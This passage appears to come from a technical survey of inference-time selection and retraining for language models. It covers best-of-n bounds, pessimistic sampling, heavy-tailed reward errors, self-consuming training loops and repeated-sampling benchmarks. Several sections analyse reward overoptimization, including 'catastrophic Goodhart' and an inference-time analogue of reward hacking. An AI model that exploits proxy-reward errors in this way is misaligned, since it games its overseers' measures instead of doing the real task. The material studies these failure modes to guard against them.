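The two terms balance near n = 1,300, at about 0.36 each. Their sum of 0.72 is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1, and the omitted constant could make it weaker. How the bound changes with $\varepsilon$ is more informative. At the best n, it shrinks as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the lower bound for all methods shrinks as $\varepsilon$. If the reward model's error were a thousand times smaller, the lower bound would also be a thousand times smaller, but the guarantee for best-of-n would shrink only about a hundredfold.

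Huang and colleagues show that the growth with n is not just an artefact of a loose upper bound. They construct cases in which C stays small, up to logarithmic factors, and best-of-n loses about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. In these cases, the reward model's errors are on outputs so rare that they turn up only when n is large. For example, a reward model that overrates one output in a thousand by 0.32, and is right about the rest, has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. Best-of-1,000 will usually draw at least one overrated output.

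For small n, a different argument shows that no method can learn enough from so few samples. Together, the two arguments show that for every n there is a case in which best-of-n loses at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, although a better method would lose only about $\varepsilon$. Even someone who knows C and $\varepsilon$ can't always choose an n that closes the gap.

Best-of-n does better under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which limits the largest ratio of $\pi^*(y)$ to $p(y)$, written $C_\infty$, instead of the average ratio. The loss from too few samples then falls exponentially, as $e^{-n/C_\infty}$, so n can stay small. With $C_\infty$ = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, about 460 samples reduce this loss to 0.01, and errors in the score add 0.21. The resulting guarantee matches the best that any method can give, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

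When a task has right and wrong answers, restricting a generator to its correct answers multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so $C_\infty$ equals C and the condition is met whenever C is moderate. For graded rewards, $C_\infty$ can be much larger than C. For example, if a target samples from the generator 99.9% of the time and otherwise returns one brilliant output that the generator produces with a probability of one in a million, its C is about 2 but its $C_\infty$ is about 1,000.

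### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-n, the single number n sets both how many outputs the system looks at and how hard it selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call inference-time pessimism. It aims for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$E_\pi[\hat r(y)] - \frac{\beta}{2}(C_\pi - 1)$$

where $C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi$ itself and $\beta$ sets the price. (Half of $C_\pi - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence, as they define it.) Since the average error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi\varepsilon^2}$, a charge for $C_\pi$ is a charge for how misleading the scores could be. This is the sense in which the method is pessimistic. The solution multiplies the generator's probability for each output by

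$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Outputs that score below $\lambda$ drop out, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest weight is around $1/\beta$, or about 10 at $\beta$ = 0.1, where a KL penalty allows about 22,000.

To sample from this distribution, the program draws n outputs and finds the $\lambda$ at which their average weight is 1. It then goes through a batch of n outputs, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an extra unselected sample. Drawing more outputs brings the program's results closer to a fixed distribution and doesn't make the selection stricter.

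The guarantee, again ignoring a constant, is a loss of at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ all three terms equal $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, so the guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant. With C = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, $\beta$ is 0.001 and the sum is 0.3, compared with 0.72 for best-of-n. This requires more samples, about $1/\beta$ times a logarithm, or some 11,500 in this example.

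These figures assume that rewards lie within a known range and that the reward model's error is small on average for the prompt in question, not just across a benchmark. The best $\beta$ depends on C and $\varepsilon$, which people using the method seldom know. With another $\beta$, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. The true reward may still decline as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it won't fall below that level.

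Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. They drew about 20,000 answers per problem from each of several small language models and used subsets to simulate different values of n. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, even though the selected answers' proxy reward kept rising. The accuracy of inference-time pessimism rose and stayed up. With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the generator, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than unselected answers, while pessimism was 0.9% more accurate, a gain within the margin of error.

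The advantage over best-of-n vanished with better reward models. With ARMO-RM, which has 7 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. On multiple-choice and harder maths questions, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, since the researchers picked the best $\beta$ for it but held n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect the gaps were small because all the tasks had right and wrong answers, and the theory predicts that a well-chosen n is already close to optimal for such tasks. So the experiment shows that accuracy rises and falls as predicted, but it doesn't test the kind of task on which pessimism should have its largest advantage.

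### Soft best-of-n

A simpler way to soften the selection is to make it random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n outputs and returning output $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and when $\beta$ is very large, each of the n outputs is almost equally likely to be returned. As n grows with $\beta$ fixed, the method approaches the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

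For rewards between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence between the two is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\beta)/n$ nats. At $\beta$ = 0.5, this is 0.09 nats with 16 samples. At $\beta$ = 0.1, where selection is stronger, it takes about 5,500 samples to bring the bound down to 1 nat.

Because the limit is a fixed distribution, increasing n eventually stops making the selection stricter. But the analysis treats the given scores as the goal and doesn't account for errors in them. Huang and colleagues point out that the KL-penalised distribution can fall short of the guarantee for pessimism whatever the value of $\beta$.

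### Counting wins instead of reward

These results all concern the average true reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* objects that nobody observes this reward for chat or creative writing. People only say which of two responses they prefer, and developers train reward models on those comparisons. The paper therefore measures error by $\varepsilon_{pw}$, the share of pairs of generator outputs that the reward model puts in the wrong order (with adjustments for ties), and loss by win rate.

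When performance is measured by win rate, the loss from errors in the score grows in proportion to n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Overoptimization therefore still occurs, and best-of-n is close to optimal only when n is chosen well. In the proofs about average reward, the cases that hurt best-of-n relied on a few rare outputs with very high reward, which have little effect on win rate.

The paper proposes picking at random from the top 1/M of the samples, which is in effect a quantilizer. This keeps the loss from errors at about $M\varepsilon_{pw}$, however large n becomes. The paper also constructs cases in which the method of Huang and colleagues does worse on win rate than this rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

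The new guarantee is useful only for mild selection or very accurate reward models. If a reward model misorders one pair in ten, $M\varepsilon_{pw}$ reaches 1 at M = 10. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then rules out nothing.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu et al., 2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the proxy rewards is and uses the estimate to choose a rule between best-of-n and a pessimistic one. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that outputs have a single ranking, since people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its method estimates the preference between every two of the n samples and computes the mixture of samples that does best against its strongest rival. The paper proves an upper bound on the loss, proportional to the error in the estimated preferences times a uniform measure of coverage, and a matching lower bound. So even without a numerical reward,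 the same error leads to a larger loss when the generator covers good outputs poorly.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL limit

Rewards between 0 and 1 limit how wrong a score can be. Many reward models have no such limits, and developers who train a generator on their scores usually add a KL penalty as a safeguard. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this safeguard can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and consider heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

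Suppose a generator's proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for large $t$. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A system that returns such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the generator, has an average proxy reward at least about 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the generator is 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. Outputs that score above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$, and returning them once in 100,000 times also adds about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

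In general, a system that returns outputs scoring above $t$ with probability $c/t$ gains at least about $c$ points, at a KL divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ rises. Any gain in proxy reward is therefore available at any KL divergence above zero. With a bell curve, the KL divergence grows without limit. If one point is one standard deviation, raising the share of outputs that score above 1,000 to 1% requires a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

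The true reward hardly changes, provided it isn't heavy-tailed as well, because in the second example the system behaves like the generator 99,999 times out of 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A stricter KL limit doesn't help, since the KL divergence can be as small as one likes. They prove that such systems exist but not that training will find them, and they note that the outcome depends on how the training proceeds. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem, but if the true reward can itself be extreme, as with stock-market profits, this also removes any incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

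Best-of-n can't exploit a heavy tail in this way. Raising a probability from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ means multiplying it by $10^{13}$, which takes at least $10^{13}$ samples. But heavy-tailed errors can still make selection useless. Suppose an output has an extremely high score $s$. Either it is a good output, with a true reward of 1 and an error of $s - 1$, or a bad one, with a true reward of 0 and an error of $s$. How far the score favours the good output depends on how much rarer an error of $s$ is than one of $s - 1$:

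- For a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the smaller error is about 13,000 times as likely at $s$ = 10, and the ratio keeps growing with $s$. Very high scores are strong evidence of quality.
- For a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose tails fall as $e^{-t}$, the ratio is 2.7 at every high score. Selecting harder eventually stops helping, but it does no harm.
- If the error's density falls as $t^{-4}$, the ratio is 1.5 at $s$ = 10 and 1.04 at $s$ = 100. The most extreme scores carry almost no information about quality.

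Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the average true reward of best-of-n approaches its maximum in the bell-curve case, levels off in the Laplace case and returns to the average of unselected outputs in the heavy-tailed case. The proof assumes that the true reward is bounded and that the errors are independent of it. In their simulations, the true reward peaked and then fell within 512 samples when the errors had very heavy tails. When the tails were milder (a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), it was still rising at 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that accept any output scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises.

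A different limit can do what the KL limit can't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence restrains the proxy reward for a wide class of heavy tails. This divergence has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

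The divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha$ = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. In the example with scores above a million, the coverage coefficient is about $10^8$ and the divergence of order 2 is 18 nats, although the KL divergence is only 0.0003.

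For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues show that if the tails of the proxy reward fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, the average proxy reward grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. This result covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as $t^{-3}$. It also bounds only the proxy reward. When the errors are independent and $\theta$ is below 1, the true reward still returns to its unselected average as $n$ grows, however slowly the proxy reward increases.

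To look for heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for texts that the larger reward model would score very highly. A language model changed to return the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. They couldn't rule out that the search had missed more extreme texts.

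Light-tailed errors alone don't prevent overoptimization, which experiments have still found in reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, whereas the reassuring theorems assume they are independent of it. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that if errors follow a bell curve but vary most on the worst outputs, then as n grows, the highest scores eventually go to bad outputs with large errors, and best-of-n does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations with such errors, the true reward peaked and then fell even though the scores had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

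## What theory says when selection is repeated or fed back

A selector that chooses once among n complete outputs can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the model alone. This limit applies to each choice separately, so a system can exceed it by choosing many times while writing a single answer, by putting chosen answers into the next prompt, or by training the model on them.

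### Choosing at every step

Suppose an answer consists of T steps, such as the lines of a proof. At each step the generator writes k possible continuations of the text so far, and the selector keeps one. By the union bound, selection makes any particular continuation at most k times as likely as it was under the generator. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so

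$$p_{\text{stepwise}}(y) \le k^T\, p(y)$$

With k = 4 candidates at each of T = 20 steps, the ceiling $k^T$ is about $10^{12}$. The generator writes 80 steps in total, as much text as four complete answers. Choosing once among 80 complete answers takes 20 times as much text and has a ceiling of 80. The 20 stepwise choices supply 40 bits of information, as much as a single choice among about a trillion answers.

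Real gains fall short of the ceiling but can still be very large. Suppose a problem's solution has 20 steps, and a generator gets each step right a quarter of the time. Without selection, it solves the problem about once in a trillion attempts. If it samples k = 4 continuations at each step, at least one is right 68% of the time, so a perfect selector completes the solution with probability $0.68^{20}$, or about 0.05%. With k = 16, the success rate rises to 82%, and the generator produces as much text as 16 complete answers.

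Selection still cannot produce an output that the model has zero probability of generating, because k times zero is zero. If truncation removes even one token that a proof needs, the model cannot generate that proof.

The other requirement is a selector that can judge unfinished work. A selector that can only check complete answers has no basis for choosing among first steps. If it picks one at random, the result has the same distribution as the generator's output, and the chance of a solution is back to one in a trillion. Mistakes also compound, so if the selector recognises a right step only 90% of the time, the chance of a solution falls from 82% to about 10%.

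The selector could have the generator finish each partial answer many times, check the results and keep the continuation that succeeds most often, but in this example that works only near the end of the solution. With three steps left, the generator succeeds once in 64 attempts. After a correct first step, it succeeds only once in $4^{19}$ attempts, or about 270 billion, so in practice the selector couldn't tell a correct first step from a wrong one. For the early steps, it needs other information, such as training on similar problems.

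### Blockwise best-of-n

Mudgal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to ordinary text, treating each block of B tokens as a step. As Beirami and colleagues describe the method, it draws n continuations of B tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there until the reply ends. If B is longer than the reply, this is ordinary best-of-n. The scores have to apply to partial replies, and Mudgal and colleagues argue that they should approximate a value function, which gives the expected final reward given the reply so far.

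Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the generator is at most the expected number of blocks times the bound for a single choice:

$$D \le E\left[\left\lceil \frac{|y|}{B} \right\rceil\right]\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

For a 200-token reply selected in blocks of 10 tokens, with n = 4, the bound is 20 times about 0.64, or 12.7 nats. Ordinary best-of-n has almost the same bound when n is a million.

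The reported practical gain is far more modest. Blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller. The bound describes how far the system could move, but much of that movement may earn little reward, because the selector commits to one block at a time and never compares the $4^{20}$ possible replies with one another. A block that scores well may lead to a poor ending.

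Errors in the scores can also do more harm when selection is repeated. The coverage coefficient of best-of-4 is at most 16/7, and over 20 blocks these factors can multiply to about 15 million. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the generator's complete replies, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument limits the average error on the selected replies only to about $3{,}900\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that limit is about 39, which is too large to be informative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a single choice among four complete replies, the limit is 0.015.

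### Putting chosen answers into the prompt

A program can also show the generator one of its earlier answers and ask for another. The cap of n times the original probability then no longer applies, because each new prompt has its own distribution. If $p_i$ is the probability of a behaviour under the i-th prompt, the union bound becomes

$$P(\text{at least one success}) \le E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right]$$

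and in general nothing keeps $p_i$ close to the probability under the first prompt. With truncation, even the support can change. An earlier text about Donald Knuth in the prompt could bring "Knuth" above the cutoff that otherwise leaves GPT-2 only "Trump" after "Donald".

To say how much this can help, one needs a theory of how earlier answers change later ones. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, treat the generator as a mixture of policies, where a policy is one way of answering, with its own probabilities for each answer. They assume that each training document holds a prompt followed by several answers, all from the same policy, and that the model has learned these documents perfectly. When the context contains earlier answers $h$, the model's predictions are then

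$$p(y \mid x, h) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid h)\,\pi_\tau(y \mid x)$$

where $P(\tau \mid h)$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that policy $\tau$ wrote the earlier answers. Those answers affect the next one only as evidence about which policy is at work.

Their algorithm, reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, draws one answer at a time. If the answer's score reaches a threshold $\gamma$, the program adds it to the context for later draws; otherwise it leaves the context alone. After n draws, it returns the highest-scoring answer of all. (In one variant, the program keeps using the original prompt until it has collected a set number of good answers.)

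Suppose a careful policy accounts for 1% of the training data and solves a certain problem 10% of the time, while a careless policy accounts for the rest and solves it 0.1% of the time. The generator then succeeds about 0.2% of the time, so independent sampling takes about 500 draws on average to find a solution. Suppose also that half of the careful policy's answers pass the threshold but only 0.5% of the careless policy's do, and that each passing answer is 100 times as likely under the careful policy. The first passing answer arrives after about 100 draws on average. Adding it to the context raises the probability that the careful policy is producing the answers from 1% to 50%, and adding a second passing answer raises it to 99%. Finding a solution this way takes about 110 draws on average.

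### What the separation theorem establishes

Yu and colleagues compare lower bounds on the number of samples. For a single best answer $a^*$ and a permitted loss $\varepsilon$, any parallel method needs at least about $(1-\varepsilon)/p(a^* \mid x)$ samples in the worst case. For a sequential method, replace $p(a^* \mid x)$ with the probability of $a^*$ under the policy most likely to produce it. Given any context built from earlier answers, the probability of $a^*$ is a weighted average over the policies, so it can't exceed the probability under that policy. If the solution in the example is treated as a single answer, the bounds are about 500 samples for parallel methods and 10 for sequential ones.

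A smaller lower bound doesn't prove that any method gets near it. For that, Yu and colleagues add a margin condition: every answer that passes the threshold must be at least $e^\Delta$ times as likely under the best policy as under any other. Let $\bar n$ be roughly the number of draws needed to collect enough passing answers to identify the best policy, and let $M$ and $M^*$ be the sample requirements for the original generator and the best policy. If $M$ is below $\bar n$, the algorithm does no better than best-of-n. If $M$ is larger, it needs, up to logarithmic factors,

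$$M^* + \sqrt{\bar n\,(M - M^*)}$$

samples. With $M$ at a million, $M^*$ at 1,000 and $\bar n$ at 100, this is about 11,000. The square root comes from a loose inequality in the proof, and the sharper expression one line earlier gives roughly $\bar n + M^*$, or 1,100. On either count the method pays off on hard problems and not on easy ones.

The gain is also limited. If the best policy makes up a share $w$ of the training data, the generator already produces each of that policy's answers with at least $w$ times the policy's own probability. Feedback can therefore make an answer at most $1/w$ times as likely on any one draw, which is 100 times in the example. It also can't add new answers to the support, because the generator could already produce every answer that any policy in the mixture can. Within this theory, feedback exceeds the original cap, but only by a fixed factor.

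The margin condition fails if the scores favour the wrong policy. Suppose a third policy writes long, confident, wrong answers that usually pass the threshold. Once a few of them are in the context, the generator writes more like them, and those pass too. Independent sampling can't get stuck like this because a bad answer has no effect on the next draw. Yu and colleagues call this risk an inference-time analogue of reward hacking, and suggest that more cautious scores or a separate threshold for each question might help.

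### The benchmark results, and how far they support the mixture

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on five sets of maths and science questions, using two Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The sets ranged in size from 30 problems, taken from a school mathematics competition called the AIME, to the 500 in MATH500. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored each solution between 0 and 1. The context held at most the three most recent solutions that had passed a threshold, which was between 0.90 and 0.97 depending on the benchmark.

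For the same number of samples, the filtered method was generally more accurate than best-of-n with both models, and it kept its lead when all methods had the same running time. With more samples, the lead persisted or grew on MATH500 and AIME 2024, but the baselines gradually caught up on the other three sets. The competition sets are small, so one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 percentage points.

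Filtering can help only if at least one solution passes the threshold. With 128 samples per question and a threshold of 0.97 on MATH500, 383 questions ended with three accepted solutions in the context, and 26 ended with none. For those 26, the method was just best-of-128. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 gave nearly the same accuracy, while 0.90 and 0.99 did noticeably worse. Always keeping the three highest-scoring solutions, however low their scores, also did worse, especially with few samples. Yu and colleagues suggest that on hard problems this rule feeds back bad solutions because there are no better ones to choose from.

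One result fits the mixture theory poorly. Yu and colleagues also ran a version without filtering, which put the most recent solutions into the context whatever their scores. In a pure mixture, unfiltered feedback can't beat independent sampling. Drawing answers one after another with the full history amounts to picking one policy at random and taking every answer from it, so the chance that all n answers fail is

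$$\sum_\tau w_\tau (1-p_\tau)^n \ \ge\ \Big(1-\sum_\tau w_\tau p_\tau\Big)^n$$

where $w_\tau$ is a policy's share and $p_\tau$ its success rate. The right-hand side is the chance that n independent samples all fail. Yet on the two hardest of MATH500's five levels, the unfiltered version did substantially better than best-of-n at 128 samples. (On the three easier levels it did slightly worse.)

This may be because the prompts told the model that its previous solutions might contain errors and asked it to criticise them briefly and write a corrected one. A model that follows this instruction uses an earlier answer as material to work on, whereas in the mixture an earlier answer is only evidence of which policy is writing. The filtered method also did better on MATH500 with a plainer prompt that offered earlier solutions as extra context, so the request for criticism isn't the whole explanation.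 Even so, the experiments don't isolate the mechanism in the theorem.

The original cap fails whenever earlier answers change the next distribution, whatever we assume about policies, but the sample counts and the $1/w$ ceiling depend on the mixture. A real model can copy a correct lemma from a failed proof or repair one line of a program, and so reach an answer that was very unlikely from the original prompt under any style of answering. Evolutionary program search relies on such improvements accumulating over many rounds, which the mixture can't represent.

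### Retraining on chosen outputs

Feedback through the context lasts only as long as the context does, but training the generator on selected outputs makes the change permanent. Such training can happen without anyone planning it. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them.

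Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when this cycle repeats. In each round the current model produces K outputs, and a person picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r$ is the reward. The next model learns the distribution of the picks, which is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\; E\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

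with the average taken over the K − 1 competing outputs. The factor is always positive and below K, so t rounds can multiply a probability by up to $K^t$. With four candidates and 20 rounds, the ceiling is again about $10^{12}$, but the final model needs no selector when someone uses it.

If a behaviour starts in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, and outputs that show it have a reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0, a person is 2.7 times as likely to pick an output that shows it as one that doesn't. When the person picks from K = 4 outputs, the behaviour's share nearly doubles in each early round. It reaches 59% after 11 rounds and more than 99.9% after 20. When K is very large, t rounds give the same distribution as ideal training with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1/t$, so ten rounds correspond to $\beta$ = 0.1.

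Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$, and stops rising only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. If the initial model gives positive probability to the outputs with the highest reward it can produce, the process converges to those outputs alone, in their original relative proportions. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because each round only multiplies its probability by a number below K.

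These results assume unlimited data. In the example, a training set of 1,000 picks would contain about two instances of the behaviour after the first round. A behaviour with probability $10^{-12}$ would almost certainly be missing, and a model that copied its training set exactly could then never produce it again, so the model's support would shrink.

Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then retrained it ten times on its own samples, chosen for how confidently a classifier labelled them airplanes. The output collapsed to airplanes. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

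### Mixing in other data

Developers can restrain this collapse by adding data from a fixed reference distribution in every round. Let the training data contain $\lambda$ parts of selected outputs for each part of reference data, and let the reference be the initial model. Ferbach and colleagues show that if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$, however many rounds follow. The same reasoning gives a cap on every single output. If no output is more than u times as likely as in the reference, then after another round none is more than

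$$\frac{1+\lambda K u}{1+\lambda}$$

times as likely, and repeating this never leads past $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$. With K = 4 and one selected output in every six training examples ($\lambda$ = 0.2), no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as likely, and the KL divergence stays below 0.92 nats. The average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than it started.

This guarantee requires the selected share of the data to be below 1/K, so with four candidates, more than three quarters of the data must come from the reference. The limit is the same whoever does the selecting, so the guarantee also covers hostile selection, but it doesn't apply when the share of reference data is smaller. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real CIFAR-10 images with adversarially curated samples and found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

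Preferences may also change as people get used to what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets the reward and the model influence each other, and finds that this alters where the process settles. It identifies preference drift and loss of diversity as risks. When the reward changes, the initial model's highest-reward outputs can change too, so they no longer define a fixed endpoint.

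### Why a real network can leave the initial support

The theorem about retraining only on selected outputs assumes that the next model can represent any distribution and exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs. A neural network does neither. All its outputs share a limited number of parameters, so training that makes one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

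A simple example shows how this can carry a process outside its initial support. Suppose a model can only generate numbers uniformly from an interval one unit wide, starting with 0 to 1. The selector keeps numbers above 0.6. Their average is 0.8, so the retrained model centres its interval there and covers 0.3 to 1.3. It can now produce numbers above 1, which the initial model could not. If the selector keeps the top 40% in every later round, the interval moves up by another 0.3 each time. If the model instead copied the selected numbers exactly, its outputs would get closer to 1 but never exceed it.

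Without truncation, a language model gives every permitted string a nonzero probability, so the question is how fast very small probabilities can grow. In the idealised process, each prompt develops separately. If none of a prompt's samples succeed, the selector has no success to pick, and a success can become at most K times as likely per round. But training a network on selected solutions to 1,000 problems also changes its answers to other problems, including some it had never solved in any sample. If it has learned a method that carries over, the probability of a correct answer to one of these can rise by much more than a factor of K. With truncated sampling, a token that was below the cutoff can rise above it.

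The same mechanism can spread faults. If the selected solutions happen to be long, the network may write longer answers everywhere, and the selector cannot reject them until they appear among its candidates.

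## Experiments with many samples and a reliable checker

The number of samples needed to find a correct answer depends on how probable that answer is, which can't be derived from theory for a real problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this by drawing up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem, all from the same prompt with the same settings, and counting the problems that had at least one correct answer. The models they tested are weak by today's standards, but a model that usually fails leaves more room for sampling to help.

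Brown and colleagues used five sets of problems. They took 128 problems each from GSM8K, which contains primary-school maths problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. Both have known final answers. The third set has 130 MATH problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. CodeContests contains competitive programming tasks with test cases. SWE-bench Lite contains real issues from software projects on GitHub, and each project's own tests check the repairs. Each attempt at an issue involves a long exchange with software tools, so they limited these to 250 attempts.

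Pass@k rose on all five sets. On MATH, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems, at 10,000. For the additional 20 or so problems, the probability of a correct answer per sample was very roughly between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests.

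The "perfect checker" for MATH and GSM8K is an answer key, which nobody has for a new problem. It covers only the final answer, so some successes may be lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, reached 57% on MATH with 10,000 samples, and guessing probably accounts for part of that. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it sound in 96.

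### Why the gains come slowly

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), a preprint that reanalyzes the same samples, puts the average success rate of a single Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer on MATH at 27%. If every problem had that rate, all 100 samples for a problem would be wrong about twice in 100 trillion tries. In the experiment, all 100 were wrong on 17% of the problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of difficulty. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that all k samples fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. Across a benchmark, the easy problems soon drop out, and those still unsolved after k samples are mostly ones with p below about 1/k. How fast the unsolved share shrinks then depends on how many very hard problems there are. If the density of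 success rates near zero is $C p^{b-1}$, for constants $C$ and $b$, the unsolved share is

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\, C p^{b-1}\, dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\, k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is another constant. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the converse also holds under mild conditions, so a benchmark that follows a power law must have this kind of pile-up near zero. They confirmed both halves of the explanation on Pythia models' MATH answers. Each problem's failure rate fell exponentially, and the success rates had the predicted tail.

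For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the unsolved share fell about elevenfold, from 17.1% to 1.56%, as k rose a hundredfold. That corresponds to a b of about 0.5, which means halving the unsolved share takes roughly four times as many samples. Two points don't establish a power law, though, and Brown and colleagues found that a power law fits some of their curves poorly, including this model's on the Lean problems.

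Because problems vary in difficulty, there is also a limit to what can be learned about a whole benchmark by drawing many answers to each problem. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for estimating a model's average accuracy, 10,000 answers to one problem are about as informative as two answers to separately chosen problems. The precision of Brown and colleagues' percentages is therefore limited by their use of 128 problems, however many answers they drew to each.

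### What a problem that is never solved shows

If 10,000 independent samples all fail, the success rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced a success at least 95% of the time. But 10,000 samples are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues face the same limit when they fit their curves. They can count the problems whose success rate is below one divided by the number of samples, but they have to assume how the rates are distributed below that threshold.

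All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code. Without truncation, a Pythia model still assigns a positive probability to every correct program that fits its length limit, so the result shows only that those probabilities are too small to be useful.

An error in the checker can also cause a failure. One of the 128 GSM8K problems had a wrong answer key, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched in 10,000 attempts. The smaller Llama model matched it at least three times and so got credit for the problem.

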